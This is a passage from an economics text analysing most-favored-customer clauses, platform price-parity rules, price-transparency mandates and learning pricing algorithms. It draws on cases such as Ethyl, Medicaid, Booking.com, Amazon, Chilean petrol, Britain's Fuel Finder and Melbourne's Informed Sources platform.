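Cooper's clause is retroactive, meaning that it protects customers who have already bought. Many supply contracts instead contain a same-time clause, which entitles a customer to any lower price the seller is currently giving someone else. A seller bound by a same-time clause can lower its price for everyone next month without owing anything for past sales, but it cannot give one buyer a discount without extending it to the customers the clause covers.

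Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 10 has 50 customers who each pay 20, and it could win a 10-unit order from a rival by charging 18. The order would earn a profit of 80. With a same-time clause, the seller would also have to cut its existing customers' price by 2, which would cost it 100, so it would refuse the order. It would accept an order for 13 units, which would earn 104. The clause therefore deters small, selective discounts but does not affect general price cuts.

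Selective discounts are hard for rivals to see, so a seller can use them to win customers without starting a price war. A same-time clause makes such discounts expensive, so it can support high list prices even where sellers could not detect each other's secret cuts.

Both types have benefits beyond protecting a buyer who bought too early or bargained badly. A retroactive clause gives buyers less reason to delay a purchase in the hope of a lower price. A same-time clause assures a manufacturer that its competitors aren't getting cheaper materials from the same supplier, and makes a long contract safer when future prices are uncertain.

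### Petrol additives and the Medicaid rule

The best-known legal test of these clauses concerned lead compounds that stopped petrol engines from knocking. Ethyl, Du Pont, PPG and Nalco were the only American firms making them in the 1970s. The firms raised their list prices 24 times between 1974 and 1979, and 20 of those times all four made the same increase on the same day. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged the industry's use of most-favored-customer clauses, early announcements of price increases, and prices that included delivery. In its initial decision, the FTC (1981) recorded that the companies denied any effect on competition.

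The Commission ruled against the practices in 1983, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling a year later. Because the firms had not agreed to adopt the practices, the court required evidence that they had intended to harm competition or had no legitimate business reason. Ethyl had begun using the clauses when it was the only producer, so it had no one to coordinate with. That history is good evidence of Ethyl's original motive, but we can infer little from it about what the clauses did after three competitors arrived.

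Ethyl and Du Pont still faced discounts from Nalco and PPG, according to Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a summary of the appeal. This fits Cooper's model, in which a seller without a clause charges slightly less than one that has it. But small firms often discount to win customers from large ones, so the clause may not explain the discounts. Environmental policy was also sharply reducing demand, which makes it hard to say what prices would have been without the clauses.

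In *The Effects of Market Practices in Oligopolistic Markets* (1981), David Grether and Charles Plott, an adviser to the FTC on the case, used experimental markets with a similar structure to test whether price competition depended on the disputed practices or on concentration alone. Prices were higher with the practices in force than without them. However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the clause because it compared the full set of practices with none, and early announcements could have raised prices without the clause.

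A cleaner test comes from American drug policy, which since 1991 has required drug makers to give Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the benefit of the best price they give other buyers. Suppose a drug costs almost nothing to make and sells for 100 a pack, and Medicaid buys 20 packs. Without the rule, a maker that wins a private order for 10 packs by offering 30% off would earn 700 from it. With the rule, the maker would also lose 30 on each Medicaid pack, leaving a gain of 100. If Medicaid bought 24 packs, the discount would lose money.

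*The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (Scott Morton, 1997) found that prices of branded drugs facing generic competition rose by 4% on average. Prices of brands still under patent did not rise significantly. Generic manufacturers raised their prices more in concentrated markets, as Cooper's model would predict if they expected the brand to compete less aggressively.

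Hospital prices hardly changed. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because hospitals are large buyers that can negotiate discounts. Scott Morton describes the overall effects as small and relatively weak. The study is still better evidence than a comparison of firms that chose the clause, because here the government imposed it.

The rule saved the federal and state governments $1.8 billion on Medicaid in 1994, according to a release from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, but higher spending at other agencies, such as the veterans' health care agency, partly offset those savings. The protected buyer's savings are therefore a poor measure of whether the rule helps buyers as a whole.

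### When a learning program sees the refund

A learning seller can respond to a retroactive most-favored-customer clause only if the profits from which it learns include the refunds. The seller may win customers as soon as it cuts its price and pay the refunds later, whereas under price matching it sees immediately that the cut has won no customers.

In the earlier example, A charges 4.29 and B charges 4.07. A's program tries 4.02 for one round and then goes back to 4.29, while B's price stays the same. The table shows the profit A's program would record.

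| When the program records the refunds | Profit recorded for the cut to 4.02 | Profit recorded for the return to 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| In the same round as the cut | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| One round later | 32.3 | 30.1 |
| Never, because another department pays | 32.3 | 32.1 |

In the first case, a program that counts only current profit learns to avoid the price cut. In the second, the clause has the opposite effect to the one in Cooper's model, because the program attributes the refunds to the high price. In the third, the clause doesn't affect the program's choices, so the firm may keep paying refunds.

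Even a program that counts future profit needs enough memory to learn that price cuts lead to refunds. A Q-learning program with no memory of past prices has only one state, so it attaches the same estimate of future profit to every price and cannot learn which prices lead to refunds. If the program remembers last round's prices, it can connect a cut with refunds in the next round, but only roughly. A last price of 4.02 could mean that the seller has just cut its price and owes refunds, or that it has charged 4.02 for weeks and owes nothing.

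Common research designs would need changes to represent a retroactive clause. The programs in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) and *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), for example, learn from the current period's profit or revenue. A simulation would have to record who bought at what price and deduct the refunds when buyers receive them.

With a 30-day refund period and a price change every ten minutes, a clause covers buyers from 4,320 rounds. If a seller in the 10-to-20 market has served 50 customers in each of those rounds at a price of 20, cutting to 19 for ten minutes would gain it 400 and make it liable for 216,000 in refunds. Random experiments with low prices would be ruinous if every buyer claimed. A firm that understood this would prevent its program from trying them, and the program would never learn how much it could earn at lower prices. The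 resulting high price would resemble those in *Learning to Charge More*, but the program would have failed to experiment because of the clause.

The seller pays those refunds only once, however long the price cut lasts. If its rival stayed at 20, the seller would recover the 216,000 after 540 rounds, or less than four days. The clause therefore discourages brief cuts and experiments much more than a permanent move to a lower price. However, rivals may respond long before the four days are over.

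The clause could also make retaliation more expensive. The programs of Calvano and colleagues typically punished a rival's cut by lowering their own price by about 0.24, and a seller that had promised refunds would owe that amount to each earlier buyer. Programs that keep prices high by punishing cuts might therefore punish less, which could make cuts profitable again. Other programs might stop cutting prices. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many earlier buyers the clause covers and whether both sellers offer it.

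No published simulation appears to have tested learning sellers with a most-favored-customer clause, so these predictions are inferences from how the programs update their estimates. A useful first experiment would keep the clause the same and vary only the round in which the program records the refunds, so that any difference in prices could be attributed to that timing.

### Price parity and platform fees

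A price-parity clause bars a platform's sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. A *wide* clause covers other platforms and the seller's own website, while a *narrow* one covers only the seller's website. Like a same-time most-favored-customer clause, price parity makes selective discounts expensive, but its main effect may be on the fee the platform charges.

Suppose one seller offers a product through two platforms that each charge a fee per sale. Production costs nothing, and sales on each platform are again 12 − 2*p* + *q*, where *p* is the price on that platform and *q* the price on the other. Without a parity clause, the seller's best price on each platform is 6 plus half that platform's fee. Both platforms then settle on a fee of 4, and buyers pay 8.

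Without a parity clause, if one platform raises its fee from 4 to 5, the seller raises its price there to 8.50, and some buyers move to the cheaper platform. The first platform's sales drop from 4 to 3, and its income falls from 16 to 15. With a parity clause, the seller must charge the same price on both platforms, so it raises both prices to 8.25. The first platform keeps 3.75 sales and earns 18.75. The other platform loses just as many sales as the first, even though its fee hasn't changed.

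| | Fee | Price to buyers | Sales per platform | Income per platform | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Parity on both platforms | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

Since each platform now shifts part of the cost of a fee increase onto the other, both raise their fees to 8. Buyers pay more, and the seller loses three-quarters of its profit. The platforms earn no more in this example because the high fees drive away so many buyers.

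The example assumes that the seller cannot leave either platform. If the seller could leave, one platform could lower its fee to 6.50, and the seller would do better to use only that platform, which would then earn about 27. The danger is therefore greatest when sellers need several platforms to reach their customers.

*The Effects of Platform Most-Favored-Nation Clauses on Competition and Entry* (Boik and Corts, 2016) finds that parity clauses typically raise platform fees and retail prices, and can keep out platforms that plan to offer a basic service for a low fee. Such an entrant cannot attract buyers with low prices if its sellers may not charge less there than on other platforms. *The Agency Model and MFN Clauses* (Johnson, 2017) also finds that parity raises prices in markets where sellers set retail prices and platforms take a share of the sellers' revenue.

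Platforms reply that they need protection against free riding. A traveller can use a booking site to compare hotels and then book directly with the hotel for less, so the site earns nothing. Suppose a room costs 100 on the site and the commission is 15. The hotel could charge 90 on its own website and earn 5 more, while the guest saves 10. If many guests did this, the site might spend less on its search tools or start charging hotels for being listed. This argument supports narrow clauses better than wide ones, because a competing platform has to provide its own search tools.

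### What happened when hotels gained more freedom

European authorities restricted parity clauses at different times, which allowed researchers to test these theories. In 2015, Booking.com gave up its wide clauses in Europe but kept narrow ones. France banned both types by law that August, and in December the German competition authority ordered Booking.com to drop its narrow clause.

*Evaluation of Best Price Clauses in Online Hotel Bookings* (Hunold, Kesler and colleagues, 2018) uses prices for nearly 30,000 hotels in several countries. After Booking.com stopped applying its narrow clause, hotels' own websites more often had the strictly lowest price. Hotels also offered rooms on Booking.com more often, which is evidence against the concern that they would leave the platform. The price differences suggest that hotels used their new freedom to charge less on their own websites than on Booking.com,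 but they don't show that the average guest paid less, because a hotel could create the same gap by raising its price on the platform.

Mantovani, Piga and Reggiani (2021) address that possibility in *Online Platform Price Parity Clauses* by examining prices on Booking.com itself. They found that these prices fell significantly in the short run after authorities acted, but that the effect was limited in the medium run. Chain hotels reduced their prices more, which is plausible because chains are more likely to have staff who manage prices across several sales channels.

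Small effects don't necessarily mean that the clauses were harmless. When ten national authorities and the European Commission surveyed hotels in 2016, nearly half said they did not know that the large platforms had changed their clauses. A seller that doesn't know it is now allowed to charge less will act as if the old rule still applied. A pricing program might detect the change by experimenting, but only if its owner had removed the old limit from its settings.

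Even without a parity clause, a platform can discourage sellers from charging less elsewhere by ranking them lower in its search results. In a separate study, Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger found that travel sites ranked a hotel lower when it charged less on other channels. This is consistent with the sites punishing discounts, but a site may also rank such a hotel lower because guests who find it cheaper elsewhere book less often. Booking.com stopped using parity clauses in the European Economic Area in 2024, when the EU's Digital Markets Act began to apply to it, so search rankings may now matter more than contracts.

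### Amazon and automated enforcement

Most sales on Amazon go through the "Buy Box", the prominent offer on a product page. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC argues that Amazon's contracts explicitly banned discounts elsewhere until 2019. The FTC also argues that since 2015 Amazon has used software that disqualifies an offer from the Buy Box if the software finds a lower price outside Amazon. Such software can enforce parity more thoroughly than a contract, because no person has to notice the violation or take the seller to court.

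The effect of this software depends on which price the seller changes. Suppose a seller has a unit cost of 10 and charges 20 everywhere. It sells 90 units on Amazon, where it pays a fee of 3 per unit, and 10 on its own website. Cutting the website price to 18 would attract 20 buyers from other shops and raise the website's profit from 100 to 240.

If the seller then has to charge 18 on Amazon too, and its sales there stay at 90, it loses 180 and the cut is unprofitable. If it keeps its Amazon price at 20 and loses two-thirds of its sales there because it loses the Buy Box, it loses 420. It therefore does best to leave its website price at 20. A seller with 60 sales on Amazon would lose 120 by matching, and would cut both prices. The software discourages discounts most among sellers that depend heavily on Amazon, while others may extend their discounts to Amazon's customers.

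American authorities allege that the result is higher prices. Rhodes reports that the FTC and the states suing with it put the cost to consumers at more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust. On 25 November 2026, the two sides filed their last major responses before trial. Judge John Chun will decide the case in Seattle without a jury. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep it.

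California's separate 2022 lawsuit goes beyond the Buy Box. The state claims that Amazon got brands such as Levi Strauss and Hanes to press Walmart and Target to raise their prices (Godoy, 2026, *Judge likely to deny California’s bid to stop Amazon’s alleged price fixing*). The judge refused to order an immediate stop to the alleged conduct and criticised the state for not showing that it was still going on (Law360, *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*). That decision did not settle whether Amazon had broken the law. The court had planned a trial for January 2027, but the judge has since called that date unrealistic.

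Consumers are also suing Amazon. In April 2026 a federal judge admitted evidence from an MIT economist who concluded that Amazon's policies had raised prices on other marketplaces. Riley (2026), in *Amazon Can't Nix MIT Economist Input On Antitrust Case*, reports that the judge pointed to a peer-reviewed model and real transaction data. The ruling means only that the evidence is sound enough to hear, and Amazon can still contest the conclusion at trial. The court later allowed consumers to sue as a group, which includes 10 million Walmart and eBay users according to Law360's *10M Walmart, EBay Users Included In Certified Amazon Class*.

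The complaint in the German case is the opposite, that Amazon forces sellers' prices *down*. According to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace*, Amazon compared sellers' offers with prices at outside retailers and removed offers it considered uncompetitive from the Buy Box. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, warned in June 2025 that systematically matching the lowest outside price could deter other online shops from offering low prices. The same argument applies to price matching, but here the platform makes third-party sellers bear the cost of matching.

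In February 2026 the authority banned the mechanism and ordered Amazon to give up €59 million in economic benefits, according to Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*. The ban still allows action against excessive prices, but Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) notes that the authority did not explain in its press release when a price is excessive. The decision is not final. Schebitz's *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027. In Japan, Amazon has loosened its pricing rule for sellers after a review by the country's competition authority, according to Seyfferth's *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer* (2026).

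Some of the sellers affected by such rules already use learning programs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of companies offering repricing software report that their algorithms learn by themselves. These programs should learn more easily from losing the Buy Box than from refunding earlier buyers, because sales drop soon after the platform's software finds the lower outside price.

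What pricing programs learn may depend on how a seller divides the work among them. Suppose the seller with 90 Amazon sales uses one program for its website and another for Amazon. The website program earns 240 at a price of 18, compared with 100 at 20, so it keeps the lower price. The Amazon program's profit then falls from 630 to 210, and cutting its own price to 18 raises that to 450. Buyers now pay 18 everywhere, and the seller earns 690 in total instead of 730. A single program that counted both profits could learn to go back to 20. Better coordination within a firm might therefore make a parity rule more harmful to buyers.

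Nobody seems to have tested this in a simulation either. The closest work includes *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), in which Q-learning platforms set prices for both buyers and sellers. A test of parity would also need sellers that learn to set prices on several channels, and platforms that adjust their fees more slowly than sellers adjust prices. A simulation with fixed fees would miss the main reason parity clauses raise prices in Boik and Corts's theory.

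## Transparency mandates: when published prices help buyers and when they help sellers

Price-matching guarantees and most-favored-customer clauses change what a seller earns from a price cut, while a transparency mandate changes who learns of the cut and how soon. As in the 10-to-20 market, a cut is more profitable when more buyers notice it and less profitable when the rival notices it sooner. Publishing prices usually informs both buyers and rivals, so a mandate can raise or lower prices.

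### What each side learns

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler treated secret discounts as the main threat to coordinated high prices. A seller that cannot see its rivals' discounts has to infer them from the customers it loses, but customers also leave for other reasons. When officials open sealed bids for a government contract in public, every bidder learns who bid low, and Stigler considered this an ideal way to detect price cutting.

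*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes collusion between sellers that can't see each other's prices. Suppose a seller in the 10-to-20 market sells 30 units instead of its usual 50. Its rival may have cut its price, or fewer buyers may have turned up, and the seller can't tell which. If sellers never reacted to a bad round, secret cuts would go unpunished, so they have to start a price war now and then even though nobody has cut. These wars lower the average price, and sellers that can look up each other's prices don't need them.

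The effect of buyers' information is harder to analyse because better-informed buyers make a price cut more rewarding and the price war that follows more damaging. Schultz (2005) found that the first effect outweighs the second when products differ, so better-informed buyers make it harder for sellers to coordinate. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) extends Schultz's model to include the time sellers take to notice a price cut.

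A simplified version uses the street with a shop at each end. The product costs nothing to make, and walking the whole street costs a buyer 4. Some of the 100 buyers know both prices, and the rest pick a shop at random. Both shops charge 10, which every buyer is willing to pay, and once a shop notices a cut, both charge the competitive price for good. If φ is the share of informed buyers and a cut stays hidden for *K* rounds, the price of 10 can last when

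$$\delta^{K} \;\geq\; \frac{10\varphi-4}{10\varphi+12}.$$

The right-hand side is the extra profit a seller earns per round while its price cut is hidden, divided by the difference between its profit per round during that time and its profit per round in the price war. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Informed buyers | Competitive price | Gain per round from the best cut | Longest a cut can stay hidden if 10 is to last |
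|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 6 | 26 rounds |
| 75% | 5.33 | 51 | 16 rounds |
| 100% | 4.00 | 113 | 12 rounds |

Suppose that before a mandate, half the buyers are informed and price cuts stay hidden from the rival shop for 30 rounds. The two shops can sustain a price of at most about 9.40. The mandate informs every buyer, but it also lets each shop see the other's cuts after one round, so the shops can now sustain a price of 10. If the shops compete both before and after the mandate, it instead halves the price, from 8 to 4.

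So the effect depends partly on whether sellers coordinate, which a regulator may not know. It also depends on what sellers could already see. If these shops took 14 rounds to notice a price cut both before and after the mandate, informing every buyer would be enough to make the price of 10 unsustainable. Buyers benefit only if they look at the published prices.

### Concrete, petrol and groceries

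Governments have mandated price transparency often enough to compare the results, although the studies differ in quality and do not all measure the same thing. The Chilean and Italian figures are changes in margins, so pump prices changed by much less.

| Market | Basis of the estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, from 1993 | Prices in the year after publication began | Prices up 15–20% |
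| Chilean petrol, from 2012 | Cities on the website against cities still waiting to join | Margins up 9% |
| German petrol and diesel, from 2013 | German stations against French ones | Prices down 1–2% |
| Israeli supermarkets, from 2015 | Prices before and after, against several control groups | Prices down 4–5% |
| Italian motorway petrol | Margins before and after roadside signs | Margins down 20% |

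Danish concrete is the standard warning that published prices can help sellers. Producers had been giving customers confidential discounts when the competition authority began to publish what each firm actually charged in three regions. Prices then rose. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, considered a building boom and a shortage of capacity as explanations and thought neither explained much. Publication had exposed the kind of discount that Stigler thought sellers struggle to detect. But as Luco notes, the data begin only after publication, so nobody can check whether prices were already rising.

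Chile offers a better test. Its petrol stations must update a government website within 15 minutes of changing a price, and the government added regions one group at a time between March and July 2012. Luco compared stations in six cities before and after each city joined. Margins rose by about 6.5 pesos a litre, by similar amounts at all four big brands, and most of the increase came within a month of the last region joining. The comparison is limited because there were only four groups of regions, and only a short period when some cities were on the website and others were not.

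The effect varied widely between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Differences in how much people searched for prices on a smartphone app, which Luco could observe by location, account for much of the pattern. Margins were higher where few people searched, rose at first as searching increased, and fell only where searching was intense. The data cannot separate drivers from station managers checking on rivals, so some of the searches may have come from managers. Luco estimates that a driver who always found the cheapest station nearby would have saved between 8 and 38 dollars a year, while the average station's annual profit rose by about 27,000 dollars.

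Germany requires stations to report every price change to a public database. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Montag and Winter in which margins there fell on average, and fell further where drivers used the information more. Drivers' use of the information mattered in Chile too, although the average effect there was the opposite. A plausible reason for the difference is that the large German chains already monitored each other closely, so the database gave drivers more new information than it gave stations. However, Chilean stations also had roadside price boards, so visible prices alone cannot explain why only the German mandate lowered margins.

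Groceries are a favourable case for publication. Shoppers could always see shelf prices but could hardly compare thousands of them across chains, and sellers would find it difficult to agree on thousands of prices without talking. Luco reports that in Ater and Rigbi's study of Israel, the differences between shops' prices shrank quickly, while the price level fell only several months later. Ater and Rigbi give some of the credit to the press, which used the data to compare chains. The Italian signs, which Rossi and Chintagunta studied, showed drivers nearby stations' prices without their having to leave the motorway. The effect may have been so large because drivers did not have to search.

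Most of these studies cover a few years at most, which may be too short to detect coordination that develops slowly. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have to tell the authorities the day before what they will charge. According to Luco's account of work by Byrne and de Roos, the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate.

A regulator can also choose how much to publish. Austria's official petrol price site shows only the cheapest stations in an area. Stations have to be cheap to appear, which gives them an extra reason to cut prices. But the site may leave out a station on a driver's way home that charges only slightly more. Saving 1 cent a litre on 50 litres comes to 50 cents, and few people would think that worth a ten-minute detour.

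### When more comparison shopping raises prices

In Chile, more searching by buyers eventually lowered margins. Cabral, Schober and Woll argue in *Search and Equilibrium Prices* (2019) that more searching can also raise them, because buyers who compare prices make competition so unprofitable that sellers have more reason to avoid it.

Their model fits the 10-to-20 market if prices can move in very small steps. Suppose half of the 100 buyers compare prices and the others are loyal, 25 to each seller. A seller can always earn 250 by ignoring the comparers and charging its loyal buyers 20, and in equilibrium both sellers earn exactly that. They vary their prices unpredictably because a rival could undercut any price it could foresee. If both charge 20 instead, each earns 500.

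In this model, coordinating costs each seller 300 a round, mainly because it risks an investigation.

| Buyers who compare | Profit from competing | Average price when competing | Extra profit from charging 20 together | What sellers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 18.11 | 100 | Compete |
| 50% | 250 | 15.49 | 250 | Compete |
| 80% | 100 | 12.75 | 400 | Coordinate at 20 |

Prices fall as more buyers compare, until the share of buyers who compare reaches 60%. Beyond that point, coordination is worth its cost to sellers, and the price jumps to 20. If the cost of coordination varies from place to place, the price rises gradually instead of jumping, and the relation between comparison and price is roughly U-shaped.

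Cabral and colleagues looked for this pattern in diesel prices in Dortmund. They could not observe who compared prices, so they used the share of young drivers among a station's customers as a proxy. The German competition authority had found that young people were more likely to use price-comparison apps. Prices were highest where that share was low or high and lowest in between, with a difference of about 2.5 cents a litre between the top and bottom of the curve. Across all of Germany, a difference of that size would come to €1.7 billion a year.

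The Chilean curve has the opposite shape, with margins highest at moderate levels of searching. Theory supports both shapes. Petrikaitė (2016), discussed by Cabral and colleagues, models whether sellers can sustain a high price and finds that this is easiest when a moderate share of buyers search. Cabral and colleagues assume that sellers can always sustain it and ask whether it is worth the risk. Luco's measure of searching is more direct than one based on young drivers, who may differ from other drivers in where they live, how far they commute and which stations they pass, and any of these could affect local prices. The Dortmund result is a reason to doubt that more searching always helps buyers, but it is weak evidence of how often more searching hurts them.

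### Britain's Fuel Finder

The newest large mandate has applied to British petrol stations since 2 February 2026. Stations must register with the Fuel Finder scheme and report any price change within 30 minutes. *Explaining Fuel Finder* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data cover 8,300 stations and feed Google Maps and Waze, so drivers can see prices in apps they already use. Chile's experience suggests that showing prices where drivers already look matters more than having a database.

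Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported in August 2026 that 97% of stations had registered with the scheme and that they sold about 99% of the country's fuel. It did not estimate the scheme's effect on prices (CMA, 2026). Average margins were 11.2 pence a litre in June 2026, higher than the 10.7 pence in 2025 but lower than the 12.7 pence the CMA had earlier reported for December and January, just before the scheme began.

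Fuel Finder's effect on prices is hard to measure, because a conflict in the Middle East pushed wholesale prices up sharply within weeks of the launch. The whole country also joined at once, so there are no stations still waiting to join to compare against, as there were in Chile. The CMA planned a fuller assessment for the autumn. It found that most retailers were pricing passively, meaning they did not cut prices promptly to win customers when their costs fell. If that continues, the better information drivers get from the scheme will not yet have given stations enough reason to compete for them.

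### One firm loses its view of the market

The cases so far concern prices that governments made public. In Australia, petrol retailers shared prices among themselves, and the competition authority tried to stop them. The five largest, BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven, uploaded the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes to a platform run by Informed Sources, a data company. In return, each could see the others' prices. Drivers could not see the live data.

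The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company and the five retailers to court in August 2014. It alleged that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price increase, watch how the others responded, and withdraw it quickly if they did not follow.

Byrne and colleagues explain in their case study how a platform lets a firm make such proposals without losing many sales. Suppose two firms charge 2.00, and one wants both to charge 2.20. If that firm raises its price in the city centre, its rival will notice, but so will drivers, and the firm will lose sales until the rival follows. If it raises its price at a quiet suburban station, it loses few sales, but the rival may not notice for hours. With the platform, a brief jump at one suburban station reaches every subscriber within minutes. They illustrate this with data from FuelCheck, a platform in another part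 of Australia that drivers can also use, so opening the data to the public does not stop sellers from signalling through it.

The parties settled in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to offer its data to consumers and app developers, and Coles agreed to leave the platform when its contract expired in April 2016. The ACCC's chair called the withdrawal "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition". Given the research available then, it was reasonable to expect more competition, since drivers would find low prices more easily and sellers would find it harder to watch each other.

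Neither happened as planned. No new price app appeared in Melbourne. Informed Sources sent people to record prices at 75 Coles stations a day, and later 98, and passed the prices on to its four remaining subscribers. Those four could still see most of Coles's prices at least daily, while Coles could no longer see theirs live.

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) measured what followed, using daily prices from about 680 Melbourne stations. Petrol prices there follow the same kind of cycle as in Klein's simulations, in which stations undercut each other until margins are close to zero and prices then jump, every few weeks in Melbourne. After Coles left, its margin was 5.9 Australian cents a litre higher, averaged over the stages of the cycle, and its big rivals' margins were 3.4 cents higher. Coles had previously cut its prices until it had no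 margin left, but now it stopped cutting when its margin reached about 5.5 cents.

### Why not knowing can pay

Trost's street shows how losing information could raise everyone's prices. When walking its whole length costs 1, the competitive price is 1, but without guarantees a shop that posts its price first charges 1.50 and the other charges 1.25. Suppose Coles posts first. If it could see its rival's 1.25 at once, its best reply would be about 1.13, the rival's would then be 1.06, and both would soon be back at 1, so the 1.50 price would not last long enough to influence anyone.

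Without live data, Coles cannot make those quick replies. Its rival knows this, so it has no reason to go below 1.25. Economists call such a restriction a commitment because it prevents Coles from doing something it would later be tempted to do, which changes how others behave now.

| | Coles's price | Rival's price | Coles's profit per 100 buyers | Rival's profit per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
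| Both can react quickly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival can | 1.50 | 1.25 | 56 | 78 |

Coles gains a little, and the rival gains much more because it also takes some of Coles's customers. This may be why no retailer had left the platform voluntarily, since each would have preferred that another one leave.

Coles's behaviour fits this explanation. Its stations made an average of 1.7 price cuts in the first tenth of a cycle while Coles was on the platform, and 0.5 after it left. Its cuts became larger, while its rivals cut as often as before but in slightly smaller steps. In a survey, the share of Melbourne drivers who named Coles as their usual station fell from 44% to 30%. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4% and other retailers' profits by between 38% and 77%. Together, Melbourne's petrol retailers earned about A$33 million more a year, or roughly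 A$24 for each household with a car.

The prices drivers paid rose by less than 5.9 and 3.4 cents. Those averages weight each stage of the price cycle equally, but people buy more fuel when it is cheap and go to cheaper stations. When the researchers compared ten months before the change with ten months after and weighted margins by estimated sales, Coles's margin rose by about 4 cents and its large rivals' margins by between 1 and 2 cents. The market shares came from a survey of fewer than 200 people in Melbourne each year, so the profit estimates are rougher than the price estimates.

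It is also hard to rule out that Coles decided to charge more for other reasons. Its prices moved away from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract expired, and the researchers can only suggest that it may have lost access to the data early. Prices in Sydney changed in the same way, but Coles left the platform there too, so Sydney can't serve as a control. Still, a retailer that only wanted higher prices would have had no obvious reason to change them less often, and the new pattern lasted through 2018. Byrne and colleagues (2025) again conclude in the published version that competition softened after Coles lost the data.

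The settlement went wrong because one firm lost the live price data while the others kept it. If all five had lost it, none would have had the kind of commitment Coles had, and all would have found it harder to signal price rises and spot cuts. The case doesn't show that sharing prices among sellers is harmless, nor does it count against informing drivers, since that part of the settlement had almost no effect. It does mean that a regulator who restricts information has to consider who will still have it, including from sources the order doesn't cover.

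Sellers can end up in unequal positions without a court case. Brown and MacKay (2023), whose theory Byrne and colleagues set out to test, found that online retailers' pricing algorithms update at different speeds. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices and profits are higher than they would be if all the algorithms were equally fast. The seller with the slowest algorithm charges the highest price and gains the least, much as Coles did.

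## What learning sellers do with more or less information

How a learning program uses a published price depends on its design. A program that stores rivals' past prices can learn to respond to a price cut. One that also has data on how buyers respond can calculate what it would have earned at a different price. Four kinds of information affect prices in different ways: what rivals did in the last round, how strong demand is, what the program would have earned at prices it didn't charge, and how a rival's program responds to prices.

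### Programs that cannot see what rivals did

Hiding rivals' actions should make punishment harder. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, using two Q-learning programs in a version of Green and Porter's model. The sellers choose quantities rather than prices, and production costs nothing. The market price is either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus their combined output. Each seller sells 100 units and earns 10,000 on average if they compete, or sells 75 and earns 11,250 on average if they maximise joint profit.

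The programs remember only last round's market price, which does not always show how much the rival sold. If one seller sold 75 units and the price was 140, its rival may have sold 75 units in a weak market or 95 in a strong one. About a third of possible prices are ambiguous in this way. The table gives Δ, the share of the possible extra profit that the programs earned.

| Demand | Programs see each other's past output | Programs see only the past market price |
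|---|---|---|
| Constant | 84% | 90% |
| 290 or 310 | 80% | 76% |
| Five levels from 250 to 350 | 84% | 72% |

When demand varies, hiding output lowers Δ by about 3 points if the changes in demand are small and 12 if they are large. Calzolari and colleagues put the effect higher, because programs that remember only the price have a smaller table to fill and so learn more easily. This advantage shows in the first row of the results, where the price reveals the rival's output anyway. Correcting for it raises the effect to about 9 points with small changes and 18 with large ones. Even then, the programs keep most of the extra profit.

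They do it by punishing low market prices. When the price falls, both programs sell more, which keeps the next price low, but slightly higher than the last. They respond less strongly each round until output returns to its old level. A program with a one-round memory has no record of how long a price war has lasted, but the last price is enough to determine how much punishment remains. As in Green and Porter's theory, the programs also start price wars after weak demand. When they remembered three rounds of prices, Δ fell to 64.5%, probably because the larger table was harder to learn.

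Both programs in this model see the same market price, so they agree on when a price war should begin. Where sellers give secret discounts, each would see only its own sales, and one might start a price war while the other noticed nothing wrong. Secrecy could therefore prevent more collusion in such markets than it did in these simulations.

A program may not need to observe its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) finds that programs can learn to punish themselves regardless of the rival's actions. If a program follows its own price cut with further unprofitable prices, the cut loses money even if the rival never reacts.

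### Programs that know how strong demand is

Information about demand changes the incentive to cut prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, two Q-learning programs sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. They observe whether demand is weak or strong before setting prices. Total sales equal 6 minus the lowest price when demand is weak, and 10 minus the lowest price when it is strong.

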